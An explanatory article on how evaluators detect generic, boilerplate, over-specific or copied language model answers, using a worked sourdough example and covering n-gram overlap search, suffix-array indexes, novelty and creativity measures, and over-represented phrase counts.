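# How evaluators tell specific and original language model answers from generic or copied ones

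## What makes an answer generic, specific or copied

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers can be true, fluent and polite but still have other faults. An answer is generic if it would serve about as well for many other questions. It can also consist of boilerplate, which is wording, sentence patterns or content that recur across many answers. Or it can contain verbatim reuse, which is text that matches something already published character for character. Readers tend to call all these faults "slop". Because the word is so loose, in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy for it from 19 experts' definitions.

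Evaluators can detect each fault only by making the right comparison. They find verbatim reuse by comparing the answer with existing texts, and boilerplate by comparing it with other answers. To measure tailoring, they compare how well the answer fits its own question with how well it fits other questions. Specificity is how many alternatives an answer rules out, which depends on what else the answer could have stated. It differs from length, and also from accuracy, since a false statement can rule out as many alternatives as a true one.

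### One question and five answers

Suppose a home baker writes, "My sourdough collapses after proofing for nine hours at 27 °C. What should I change?" Proofing is the stage in which yeast fills the dough with gas before baking. Dough that proofs too long becomes too weak to hold the gas, so it sinks. The five answers below are invented, as are the study in D and the baking page E comes from.

- A: Sourdough can collapse for many reasons. Check that your ingredients are fresh, follow your recipe carefully and keep an eye on your timing. With practice you will find what works for you.
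- B: Nine hours is too long at 27 °C; the dough has overproofed. Try four hours, and bake once a fingertip dent fills back slowly.
- C: Thank you for the details. What has happened here is that nine hours is too long for dough to proof at 27 °C, which means that it has overproofed. My own suggestion would be to try four hours, and to bake once a fingertip dent fills back slowly.
- D: Nine hours is too long at 27 °C; the dough has overproofed. Try four hours, and bake once a fingertip dent fills back slowly. A 2019 study of 212 home bakers found that this prevents 83% of collapses.
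- E: Overproofed dough sinks because its gluten can no longer hold the gas. In a warm kitchen, shorten the proof and bake while the dough still springs back when you press it. (Copied word for word from a baking page.)

B is the best answer. It names the cause, gives a new time, and adds a visible sign of when to stop, because flours and starters differ. C should come a close second, since it has the same content but takes 48 words instead of 24. D is B plus a fabricated finding, and a baker who trusts it may well repeat the figure to others. E gives sound advice in somebody else's prose, which a magazine editor would mind even if the baker might not. A is harmless but nearly useless. People could argue about the order of A, D and E.

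### Existing texts

Evaluators usually look for copied text by matching n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). "The dough has overproofed" is a 4-gram. Short n-grams appear in many unrelated texts, so a match is weak evidence of copying unless n is large. Researchers often use 13 words, and recent models seem to copy few sequences of that length. *StoryScope* (2026) compared model-written stories with the human stories they were meant to parallel, and fewer than 1% of those by GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 shared a 13-gram with the human original beyond what chance would produce. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock rhetorical figure, GPT models wrote whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Outside the abstract, the generated papers shared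 almost no 13-grams with the real ones, so prose can be formulaic without being copied.

Counting matching characters with a lower length threshold finds more overlap. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary writing tasks to 2024 models and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the output. Their overlap rate, the share of an answer's characters that lie inside matching strings of at least 50 characters, averaged between 7% and 15%, depending on the model. Some matches were distinctive enough to suggest memorisation. Others were phrases that two people could easily write independently, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

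So a raw overlap rate should be compared with the rate in human writing for the same task. In that study, the median human text had an overlap rate of zero for short stories and explanations of everyday questions. The median for models was as high as 7.5%.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, found the opposite ordering, with human text matching the reference collection most. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Aerni and colleagues used only human texts that were absent from their collection. Anand and colleagues took human passages from public datasets and searched an index of public text from before 2023, so some passages probably matched their own published copies. A human baseline therefore means little unless one knows whether the collection contains the human texts themselves.

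The more useful comparison in that paper is between base models, which developers train on ordinary text, and the assistants they make by training those models further. Anand and colleagues had both kinds continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. The assistants' text matched existing text less than the base models' text did, but its style was far more recognisable. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'.

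### Other answers

To find that kind of sameness, an evaluator has to collect many answers and compare them. The evaluator can count the n-grams the answers share or measure how similar their embeddings are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts close in meaning get similar lists. If two lists are treated as arrows, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated.

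*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) uses both measures to compare feedback on student essays from six models with feedback from people. The models' comments had 45–98% more word overlap with one another than the human comments did, and 27–50% more embedding similarity. Their content was also narrower, with corrections making up 56% of model comments and 25% of human comments.

Embedding similarity can mislead because it also reflects format and length. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of 105 models, an embedding measure ranked ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but the distance turned out to come from its wordiness and formatting. When the survey restricted every model to one-word answers, ernie-4.5 ranked in the more conformist half.

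Answers are sometimes right to be similar. Most competent answers to the sourdough question, for example, will correctly blame overproofing. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types by what should vary between answers. The name of the largest Spanish-speaking country should never vary, a maths problem should keep its answer but may vary in method, and each new riddle should differ from the last. People then judged whether pairs of answers differed in a way that mattered. Word overlap correlated with those judgments at 0.63 and embeddings at 0.78, while language models told which kind of difference counted for the task reached 0.90 to 0.94. The sample was small, at 105 pairs, but the direction of the result makes sense.

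The law requires some text to be copied or repeated, so an evaluator who counts such passages as boilerplate needs a list of exceptions. The health warning in eCFR's *Mandatory label information*, part of the US federal regulations, must appear word for word on alcoholic drinks, so a model drafting a beer label should copy it exactly. The same goes for the disclaimer in the FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), which states that the agency has not evaluated a supplement's claims. A New York statute, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Notifications*, requires operators of AI companions to remind users at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. That requirement took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

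### Other questions

Answer A would hardly change if the baker had asked about a dense loaf, a pale crust or a cake. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for this kind of generic reply, which Google researchers built for a chatbot named Meena. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer would be specific to this one.

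GenericBot was built to show why evaluators should ask whether a reply is specific as well as whether it is sensible. The program answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. They judged none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's.

Those workers rated something closer to tailoring than to specificity, and evaluators still treat the two as one quality. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how rewording affects automated grading, includes among its sample instructions a yes-or-no question about whether a response is both "specific and tailored" to its conversation. An answer can have one quality without the other. An exact recipe for rye crispbread would be highly specific but no use to this baker. "Yes, nine hours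 at 27 °C does sound like the trouble with your sourdough" fits the question but doesn't tell the baker what to do.

### What the answer could have stated

A 2022 experiment gives the cleanest definition of specificity, though only for simple facts. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, gave models sentences with a missing word, such as "Toronto is located in ___". "Ontario" and "Canada" are both correct. "Ontario" is more specific because it implies "Canada", while "Canada" leaves every other province open. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they assembled more than 20,000 such pairs across five relations, including birthplace, occupation and location. For each relation $r$ they computed

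$$p_r = \frac{1}{|T_r|}\sum_{(x,\,y_1,\,y_2)\in T_r}\mathbf{1}\big[c(y_1\mid x,r) > c(y_2\mid x,r)\big]$$

Here $T_r$ is the set of test items, $x$ is the subject (Toronto), $y_1$ is the more specific answer, $y_2$ is the more general one, and $c$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The result is the share of items on which the model assigns the more specific answer a higher probability, and 0.5 means no preference.

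The five models averaged between 57% and 63%, but all of them scored slightly under 50% on location questions like the Toronto one. People who chose the more specific answer in 400 of the pairs agreed with the database about 97% of the time, so the distinction was clear enough. These were small models from 2018 and 2019, and their scores aren't evidence about current assistants. The definition is still useful, but it works only where one answer implies another. "Try four hours" implies "change your timing", so B is more specific than A on that point. Neither "try four hours" nor "watch the fingertip dent" implies the other, so no formula of this kind can rank them.

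A more specific answer is also not always better. The philosopher Paul Grice held that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs but asserts only what they know. Someone unsure exactly where a cyclist was born can just say "in Australia". Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether models do this, using made-up names for which any specific birthplace would be wrong. They compared the probability that models assigned to a wrong specific answer with the probability of a true general one, such as "his hometown". In the Pythia family of research models, the smaller ones favoured the general answer and the larger ones favoured the wrong specific one. This doesn't overturn the 2022 result, since Huang and colleagues offered two true answers. Pythia models also aren't trained as assistants, but the larger ones erred in the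 same direction as answer D.

Some scoring instructions would reward that error. *Same Text, Different Numbers*, a 2026 study of text measures that rely on language models, includes instructions that define specificity by the presence of names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, and that bar the model from using outside knowledge. D contains a date and a percentage that B lacks, so a model that followed these instructions would score D higher.

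### Judges, and how far they agree

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. Developers train a reward model to score answers as people would, often so that they can use the scores to train other models. The term "preference model" covers both. Either can have a length bias, which means that it favors longer answers more than their content justifies, and it then ranks C above B.

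Human judges have a different problem, which is that they often disagree about what counts as generic. Raw agreement hides how much. Suppose two readers each mark 10% of answers as generic, entirely at random. They will agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because both leave most answers unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. The two random readers get a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

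The workers who rated Meena's replies agreed on specificity 66% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that handles more than two raters, was 0.30. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. The workers agreed somewhat more on whether a reply made sense, with 76% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.42. Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable model judges are. Srinivas and colleagues report that their judge matched human labels of specificity 87.4% of the time, but they don't correct that figure for chance, and their models gave specific answers most of the time, which makes chance agreement more likely.

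### The five answers under four tests

The entries below are a reader's estimates of what each comparison would show for the sourdough answers.

| Comparison | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing texts: long matches | none | none | none | none | all of it |
| Other answers: recurring material | nearly all | the diagnosis | the diagnosis and the opening | the diagnosis | the diagnosis |
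| Other questions: tailoring | low | high | high | high | middling |
| Possible statements: alternatives ruled out | few | many | as many as B | more than B | some |

A search for copied text rates A and B the same. A check for boilerplate flags A but not E. A check for tailoring cannot distinguish B from C or D, and a check for specificity ranks D highest.

No weighted average of the four scores can place B ahead of D, because D does at least as well as B in every row. B does better than C, but the two would tie without the thank-you at the start. An evaluator has to consider length to separate B from C, and look for the study to separate B from D.

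## Finding text copied word for word

Of the five sourdough answers, a search of existing texts would catch only E. An evaluator first chooses and indexes a collection of texts, then finds the longest match around each part of the answer. The evaluator then removes anything that came from the prompt, ignores short matches and compares the result with human writing. Published figures on copying differ widely, often because researchers take these steps differently.

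### Choosing a collection

The best collection to search is the model's own training data, because a match shows that the model could have learned the passage from it. Few developers publish this data. OLMo and Pythia, two families of research models, are among the exceptions, so much of the detailed work on copying studies models that few people use.

An evaluator can't search a commercial model's training data and has to search a substitute. The web text that Aerni and colleagues searched ends in March 2022, while some of the assistants they tested had knowledge cutoffs as late as 2024. Their search couldn't find passages from newer pages or private sources, so the true overlap rates were probably higher than reported.

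Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, had the same problem with GPT-4, because its knowledge cutoff was two years later than that of their collection of 900 million web documents. They instead had three open models continue 150,000 sentences from the web, and searched those continuations for matches with GPT-4's text. A match there suggests boilerplate more than copying, since it shows only that GPT-4 phrases things as other models do.

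### Looking up any string

Reading through trillions of words for every phrase would take far too long. A suffix array avoids this by sorting the collection's suffixes in advance. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some word to the end. Suppose the whole collection is "the dough rose and the dough sank". It has seven suffixes, which the table lists in alphabetical order.

| Place in the list | Starts at word | Suffix |
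|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the dough sank |
| 2 | 2 | dough rose and the dough sank |
| 3 | 6 | dough sank |
| 4 | 3 | rose and the dough sank |
| 5 | 7 | sank |
| 6 | 1 | the dough rose and the dough sank |
| 7 | 5 | the dough sank |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 2, 6, 3, 7, 1, 5. A program doesn't need to store the right-hand column, because it can read each suffix from the original text. All the suffixes that begin with "the dough" sit together, in places 6 and 7, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 1 and 5. To find those places, the program checks the middle entry of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. A list of 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

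In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built indexes of this kind for five trillion tokens. The older approach, storing a count for every n-gram, is impractical for long strings because the tables grow almost exponentially with n. For a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-grams alone would fill 28 terabytes. The suffix array, stored alongside the text, takes seven bytes per token, or about ten terabytes for the same collection. It handles strings of any length, and a lookup takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

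An evaluator checking an answer doesn't know in advance which strings to look up. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the longest match starting at every token of an OLMo answer. It needs only one lookup per token, in which it searches for all the text from that token to the end of the answer. That text is almost never in the collection, but the search still ends at the place in the sorted list where it would have been, and one of the two entries next to that place begins with the longest match. If the text were "dough rose slowly", it would fall between places 2 and 3 in the table, and the longest match would be "dough rose", which begins the suffix in place 2.

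OLMoTrace then drops any match that lies inside a longer one and keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or to contain rare words. Keeping the longest matches instead turned up less relevant documents. OLMoTrace shows the user up to ten documents for each match. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the search through 4.6 trillion tokens of training data took about 4.5 seconds.

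In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there or from some other page. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of the model's words or as evidence that those words are true.

### Deciding which matches count

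A user may ask for an essay about a famous quotation, and the model will then naturally repeat it. Aerni and colleagues therefore shortened each match by the longest string that it shared with the prompt. If $m_j$ is the length of the longest match that starts at character $j$ of the answer, and $p_j$ is the length of the longest string that this match shares with the prompt, each character $i$ gets the value

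$$\ell_i = \max_{j \,\le\, i \,<\, j+m_j} (m_j - p_j)$$

which is the largest shortened length of any match that covers it. For an answer of $n$ characters,

$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\ell_i \ge 50\big]$$

Suppose an answer contains a 90-character match, and 60 of those characters are the quotation from the prompt. The other 30 are too few, so none of the match counts. If the match is 120 characters long, 60 characters remain outside the quotation, and the whole match counts, including the quotation, because the model has probably reproduced a longer existing passage around it.

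This discount would hide the copying that Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found in Gemini 3 Pro. They gave six models sample reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers and asked for text in the same style. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the sample was below 0.265, as measured by an embedding model that recognises authors. Pairs of human reviews averaged 0.197 when the same person had written both and 0.371 when different people had. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to be the best mimic, but it had reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. Evaluators of style imitation should therefore report overlap with the prompt separately.

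The minimum length for a match is harder to settle. Fifty characters is only eight or nine English words, and people often write the same eight words independently. Studies of memorisation usually require 50 tokens, which is 150 to 200 characters. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, give some evidence for the 50-token rule. They took sentences that did not occur in a model's training data and searched the data for parts of them. The longest matching part averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and none exceeded 49.

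But a 50-token minimum would miss answer E, whose 31 words (roughly 40 tokens) are all copied. Short answers need a lower threshold, or a separate check for whether the whole answer appears somewhere. That check raises false alarms, since most of the whole-output matches that Barmina and colleagues counted were trivial, such as "Thank you!".

The last step is to compare the model's text with human text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) shows how much the choice of human text matters. The researchers tested Pythia models, which were trained on a collection called the Pile. They first compared the models' text with documents that the Pile's makers had held back from training. A quarter of these documents shared a 50-token string with the training data, and 2.4% appeared there in full, at least in their first 1,000 tokens. People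 don't repeat each other at that length by chance, so the held-back set must have contained duplicates. The researchers then used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. Pythia's text looked more original than the held-back documents at every string length, but less original than the newer texts for strings of more than four tokens.

Humans also plagiarise. In the film reviews that Aerni and colleagues used as one of their baselines, the average overlap rate was over 7%, although the median was zero. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, they found that 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites. The median summarises ordinary human writing in these reviews better, because a few plagiarised reviews can raise the average.

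### N-gram novelty

The overlap rate depends heavily on its threshold. N-gram novelty avoids a single threshold, because the evaluator computes it for many values of $n$ and plots the results as a curve. For an answer $Q$ and a collection $C$,

$$\text{novelty}_n(Q) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } Q \text{ that do not occur in } C}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } Q}$$

Merrill and colleagues illustrate this with letters in place of words. The collection consists of two documents, "hello" and "world", and the answer is "lloyd". One sentence in their paper mistakenly defines the measure as the share of n-grams that did occur in the collection, but the abstract and the example both use the share that did not.

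| n | n-grams in "lloyd" | Not in the collection | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

The curve never falls as $n$ grows, because if a string occurs in the collection, so does every part of it. Merrill and colleagues also compute a single number, the average length of the longest matching string that ends at each position. For "lloyd" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the average is 1.4.

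The program Rusty-DAWG indexes the collection as a network of states. It moves through the network as it reads the text being checked, one token at a time, and keeps track of the longest match ending at the current token. The time per token doesn't depend on the size of the collection, but the index needs about 29 bytes for each token in the collection, four times as much as infini-gram's suffix array.

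### How much models copy

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, made the first broad measurements of this kind with a set of tests called RAVEN. They gave the openings of unseen documents to three small models trained on Wikipedia and to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2–3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. For sequences longer than about six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

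GPT-2 sometimes, however, copied passages of more than 1,000 words. One 100-word passage that all three Wikipedia models generated appears 56 times in their training data, which includes 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, an annual rowing contest. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models copy at such length mainly when the training data repeats a passage, and they found that the copied passages appeared there much more often than random ones.

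Merrill and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in the largest Pythia model. They found that 8% of its two-token sequences were novel, compared with 5% in recent human text. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93% and 98%. They suggest that the larger models and training sets may explain the change. The baseline may matter just as much, because McCoy and colleagues compared their models with held-back documents, and Pythia also looked original when compared with that kind of text. McCoy's team also let the models choose only among the 40 most likely next words, and similar restrictions lowered novelty in Pythia.

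Model size also mattered within the Pythia family, where the average length of the longest match rose from 4.2 tokens in the smallest model to 6.2 in the largest. The average for human text was 4.7.

The study by Aerni and colleagues was the first large test of commercial assistants on ordinary requests, with 3,696 prompts across 15 writing tasks. Average overlap was 7% to 15%, but it varied widely between tasks. It averaged over 27% for encyclopedia articles, and explanatory writing in general had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Half the outputs for prompts from a Reddit short-story forum contained no 50-character match. Some of the overlap occurs because there are only so many ways to state a fact. But articles about events from before a model's knowledge cutoff had almost twice the overlap of articles about later events, which suggests that memory of particular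 texts also plays a part.

Only about 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Six of the nine longest matches that the researchers examined contained code. Telling the models to write text that nobody could find online reduced average overlap from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Some outputs still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. For a user worried about plagiarism, the longest match therefore matters as well as the average overlap.

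Those models are now old. The best measurements for newer ones come from Barmina and colleagues, who searched the full training data of OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models. A match of at least 50 tokens appeared in 0.4–0.9% of outputs when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and in 1.4–2.8% when it was a sentence from a document that was similar to the training data but not in it. These figures are for one output per prompt, so they understate the risk for someone who generates several versions. With ten outputs per prompt, at least one contained such a match for 3–7% of the everyday sentences and 11–16% of the others.

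With no prompt, 41% of OLMo 3's outputs contained a match of that length. Most of the examples the researchers inspected were code or coding exercises, and in another model they were often software licences. A sentence from an academic paper also tended to lead into a standard copyright notice. Much of the text that a strict search for copying finds is therefore boilerplate, which people wouldn't usually call plagiarism.

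All three were base models, and Barmina and colleagues caution that further training as an assistant could change the rates in either direction. *Mimir* (2026) introduces a model with fewer than two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An audit in the paper found only two matches of 50 or more tokens from 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English. The paper reports these as shares of the training documents, such as 0.0000029%. Such a percentage depends mostly on the number of training documents and cannot be compared with a share of outputs.

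Outsiders cannot run such searches on the latest commercial assistants, whose training data is private.

### Near copies and borrowed ideas

If a writer changes every tenth word of a passage, an exact search will find no match longer than nine words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this problem in code, where renaming variables doesn't change what the program does. After variables were renamed, OLMoTrace traced seven-token snippets better than a rival method, HST, but fell 30 to 45 points behind on snippets of more than 15 tokens. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the true source comes first in the results, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. Although longer passages are normally easier to trace, these contained more renamed variables, which broke them into short pieces that many other programs share.

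Several methods can detect copied text despite small changes. Barmina and colleagues use one called near-verbatim recall. A program finds blocks of matching words, joins neighbouring blocks that appear in the same order, discards the short ones and divides the number of words left by the length of the source. This method requires a candidate source. Finding one in a collection of a trillion words is harder, because the number of possible variants of a phrase grows exponentially with the phrase's length.

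*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by building up the variants one word at a time and dropping any that do not occur in the collection. For "olympics gold medal", the program first lists words similar to "olympics", then two-word phrases similar to "olympics gold", and so on. It drops most combinations early. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

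To score a variant of the same length as the original, the program compares the two word by word. If $c_i$ is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of the $i$-th pair of words, the similarity of the two phrases is

$$1 - \log_{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_i \big(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\big)\Big), \qquad \beta = 10{,}000$$

"Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have a similarity of 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62. The least similar pair mostly determines the score, but the other pairs lower it slightly. Extra or missing words also reduce the score, though an extra "the" reduces it less than a more informative word does.

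Embeddings can also match phrases that differ in meaning, as with the bronze and gold medals. They place words close together when people use them in similar contexts, so "try four hours" and "try six hours" would probably count as near matches too, even though the extra two hours might ruin a baker's loaf. A person has to read the near matches before calling anything a copy.

None of these methods can reliably recognise an idea restated entirely in new words. Embeddings of whole passages can find texts on the same subject, but Yoneda and colleagues say they capture only coarse similarity of topic. A search for E would bring up many pages that explain why overproofed dough sinks. Most of their authors are stating a well-known fact, and the similarity score doesn't show who, if anyone, borrowed from whom.

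### Whether uncopied text is original

Lu and colleagues proposed the Creativity Index, a measure of creativity based on how much of a text is copied. They first compute a text's uniqueness at length $L$, the share of its words that lie in no matching n-gram of $L$ or more words. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of lengths. In the "lloyd" example, with letters again standing in for words, the matching string "llo" covers three of the five letters, so uniqueness is 2/5 at lengths 2 and 3. Nothing matches at length 4, so uniqueness there is 1, and the sum over the three lengths is 1.8.

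The index was 52% higher for published novels than for stories by models, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference. About 13 documents on average accounted for half the words in a model's text, compared with 41 for a human one. The human writers were professionals and famous speakers, though, and the models, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, are several generations old.

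Lu and colleagues found that training models to give answers that people prefer lowered the index by 30% on average. This conflicts with the later finding by Anand and colleagues that assistants match existing text less than base models do. The two studies tested different models, which may fully explain the conflict. But the index fell by only 9% when Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, which suggests that the training had mostly pushed the models towards familiar phrasing. The effect would then depend on how much weight a study gives to short phrases.

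Calling the index a measure of creativity assumes that unusual wording is creative. McCoy and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that random nonsense would be highly novel, and in their tests every change of settings that raised novelty also lowered a rough measure of quality. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 26 professional writers. They read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages on the same subjects by two OLMo models, along with a few by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. They judged whether individual phrases made sense on their own, made sense in context and were novel, producing 8,618 annotations. A phrase counted as creative if it passed all three tests.

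The researchers measured the novelty of each phrase by its perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict from a collection:

$$\text{perplexity} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\Big)^{-1/N}$$

To estimate each probability $P$, infini-gram finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the collection and counts how often the next word follows it. In the dough collection, "rose" follows "the dough" one time out of two, so its probability is 1/2. Perplexity is thus similar to n-gram novelty but graded, since it distinguishes a rare continuation from a common one even when both occur in the collection.

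An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge a phrase creative (the odds ratio was 1.96). But the writers found only about 7% of all phrases novel, so most phrases in any large group were bound to fall short. Even in the most novel quarter by this measure, about 91% of the judgments were negative. It is perhaps more informative that 79% of the distinct phrases in that quarter were not judged creative by any writer who read them.

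Perplexity can also miss creative phrases, a quarter of which had below-average perplexity. "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses common words in an ordinary order, and a writer praised it for showing the distance between a couple. In contrast, GPT-5 described somebody saying blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was highly novel but made no sense to a reader in context. This was a general tendency in the OLMo models' text, where an increase of one standard deviation in perplexity reduced the odds that a phrase made sense in context by about 16% for the older model and 38% for the newer one. In the human text, it made no difference. These models often departed from common wording without a reason, which people seem not to do.

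The Creativity Index still has some use. Saakyan and colleagues tested it on pairs of passages in which trained writers and language models had imitated famous authors, and a higher index predicted which passage experts preferred (odds ratio 1.66). A model judge's count of novel phrases predicted their preferences slightly better, and the index added little to the prediction when combined with that count.

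The index is riskier for practical answers than for fiction. Answer B uses the words any baker would use, so it would probably get a low score. Answer D would score higher, because nobody has published the sentence about its invented study.

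## Counting stock phrases and sentence templates

Answer A copies nothing, so a search for matching text would not flag it. Boilerplate has no single source, so an evaluator has to count how often a phrase appears in model text and how often people use it in the same kind of writing.

### Over-represented phrases

The usual measure is a ratio. For a word or phrase $p$,

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

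where each $f$ is the number of uses divided by the length of the collection. The evaluator computes the ratio for every word and short phrase, then ranks the results. The counts below are invented, and stand for 500,000 words of baking advice by a model and two million words by people.

| Phrase | Model count | Human count | Model rate per million | Human rate per million | Ratio | Log-likelihood |
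|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with practice you | 60 | 12 | 120 | 6 | 20 | 134 |
| symphony of crumb | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 11 |
| the dough has | 450 | 1,500 | 900 | 750 | 1.2 | 11 |

The first two phrases have the same ratio, but five uses could all come from one odd answer. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) therefore uses the ratio only to show the direction of a change, and measures its strength with a log-likelihood score:

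$$LL = 2\sum_i O_i \ln\frac{O_i}{E_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the phrase's count in each collection and $E_i$ is its expected count if it were equally common in both. The 72 uses of "with practice you" would be expected to split 14.4 to 57.6, and the actual split of 60 to 12 gives a score of 134. "Symphony of crumb" scores a twelfth of that because it appears a twelfth as often.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, used the ratio to compare the fiction of 67 models. They listed each model's 120 most over-represented words and 40 most over-represented three-word phrases, counting only those that appeared in response to at least three prompts. "Flickered" was on the lists of all but one model (98.5%), and "voice barely whisper" was on 68.7%. The program drops very common words before counting, so it recorded "voice barely above a whisper" as "voice barely whisper".

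The second figure, for phrases, is better evidence than the first, for single words, because its human baseline was fiction from Reddit and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The baseline for single words was wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies in English generally. Human novelists also write "muttered", "nodded" and "grinned" more often than people do in general, and those words were on more than 70% of the lists too. The result for "flickered" therefore probably reflects the genre as well as the models. "Containment" and "addendum" were on about three quarters of the lists, which may have more to do with the prompts than with the models.

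Paech and colleagues caution that such lists apply only to the kind of writing they came from. Phrases about whispers, for example, rarely come up in baking advice or business reports. Researchers can match subject and genre by having models continue human texts. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, that did this with 500-word passages. In that study, GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

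### Excess vocabulary

The largest studies of non-fiction compare recent scientific papers with older ones, so researchers don't have to guess which models and prompts the papers' authors used. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million abstracts. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend to 2024 to get an expected share $h$, and compared $h$ with the observed share $o$.

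The ratio of observed to expected frequency, $o/h$, highlights rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected. The difference, $o-h$, highlights common words such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. In 2024, 454 words exceeded the researchers' thresholds, compared with 190 in 2021, during the COVID pandemic. Almost all of the 2024 words were stylistic, whereas almost all of the 2021 words related to subject matter.

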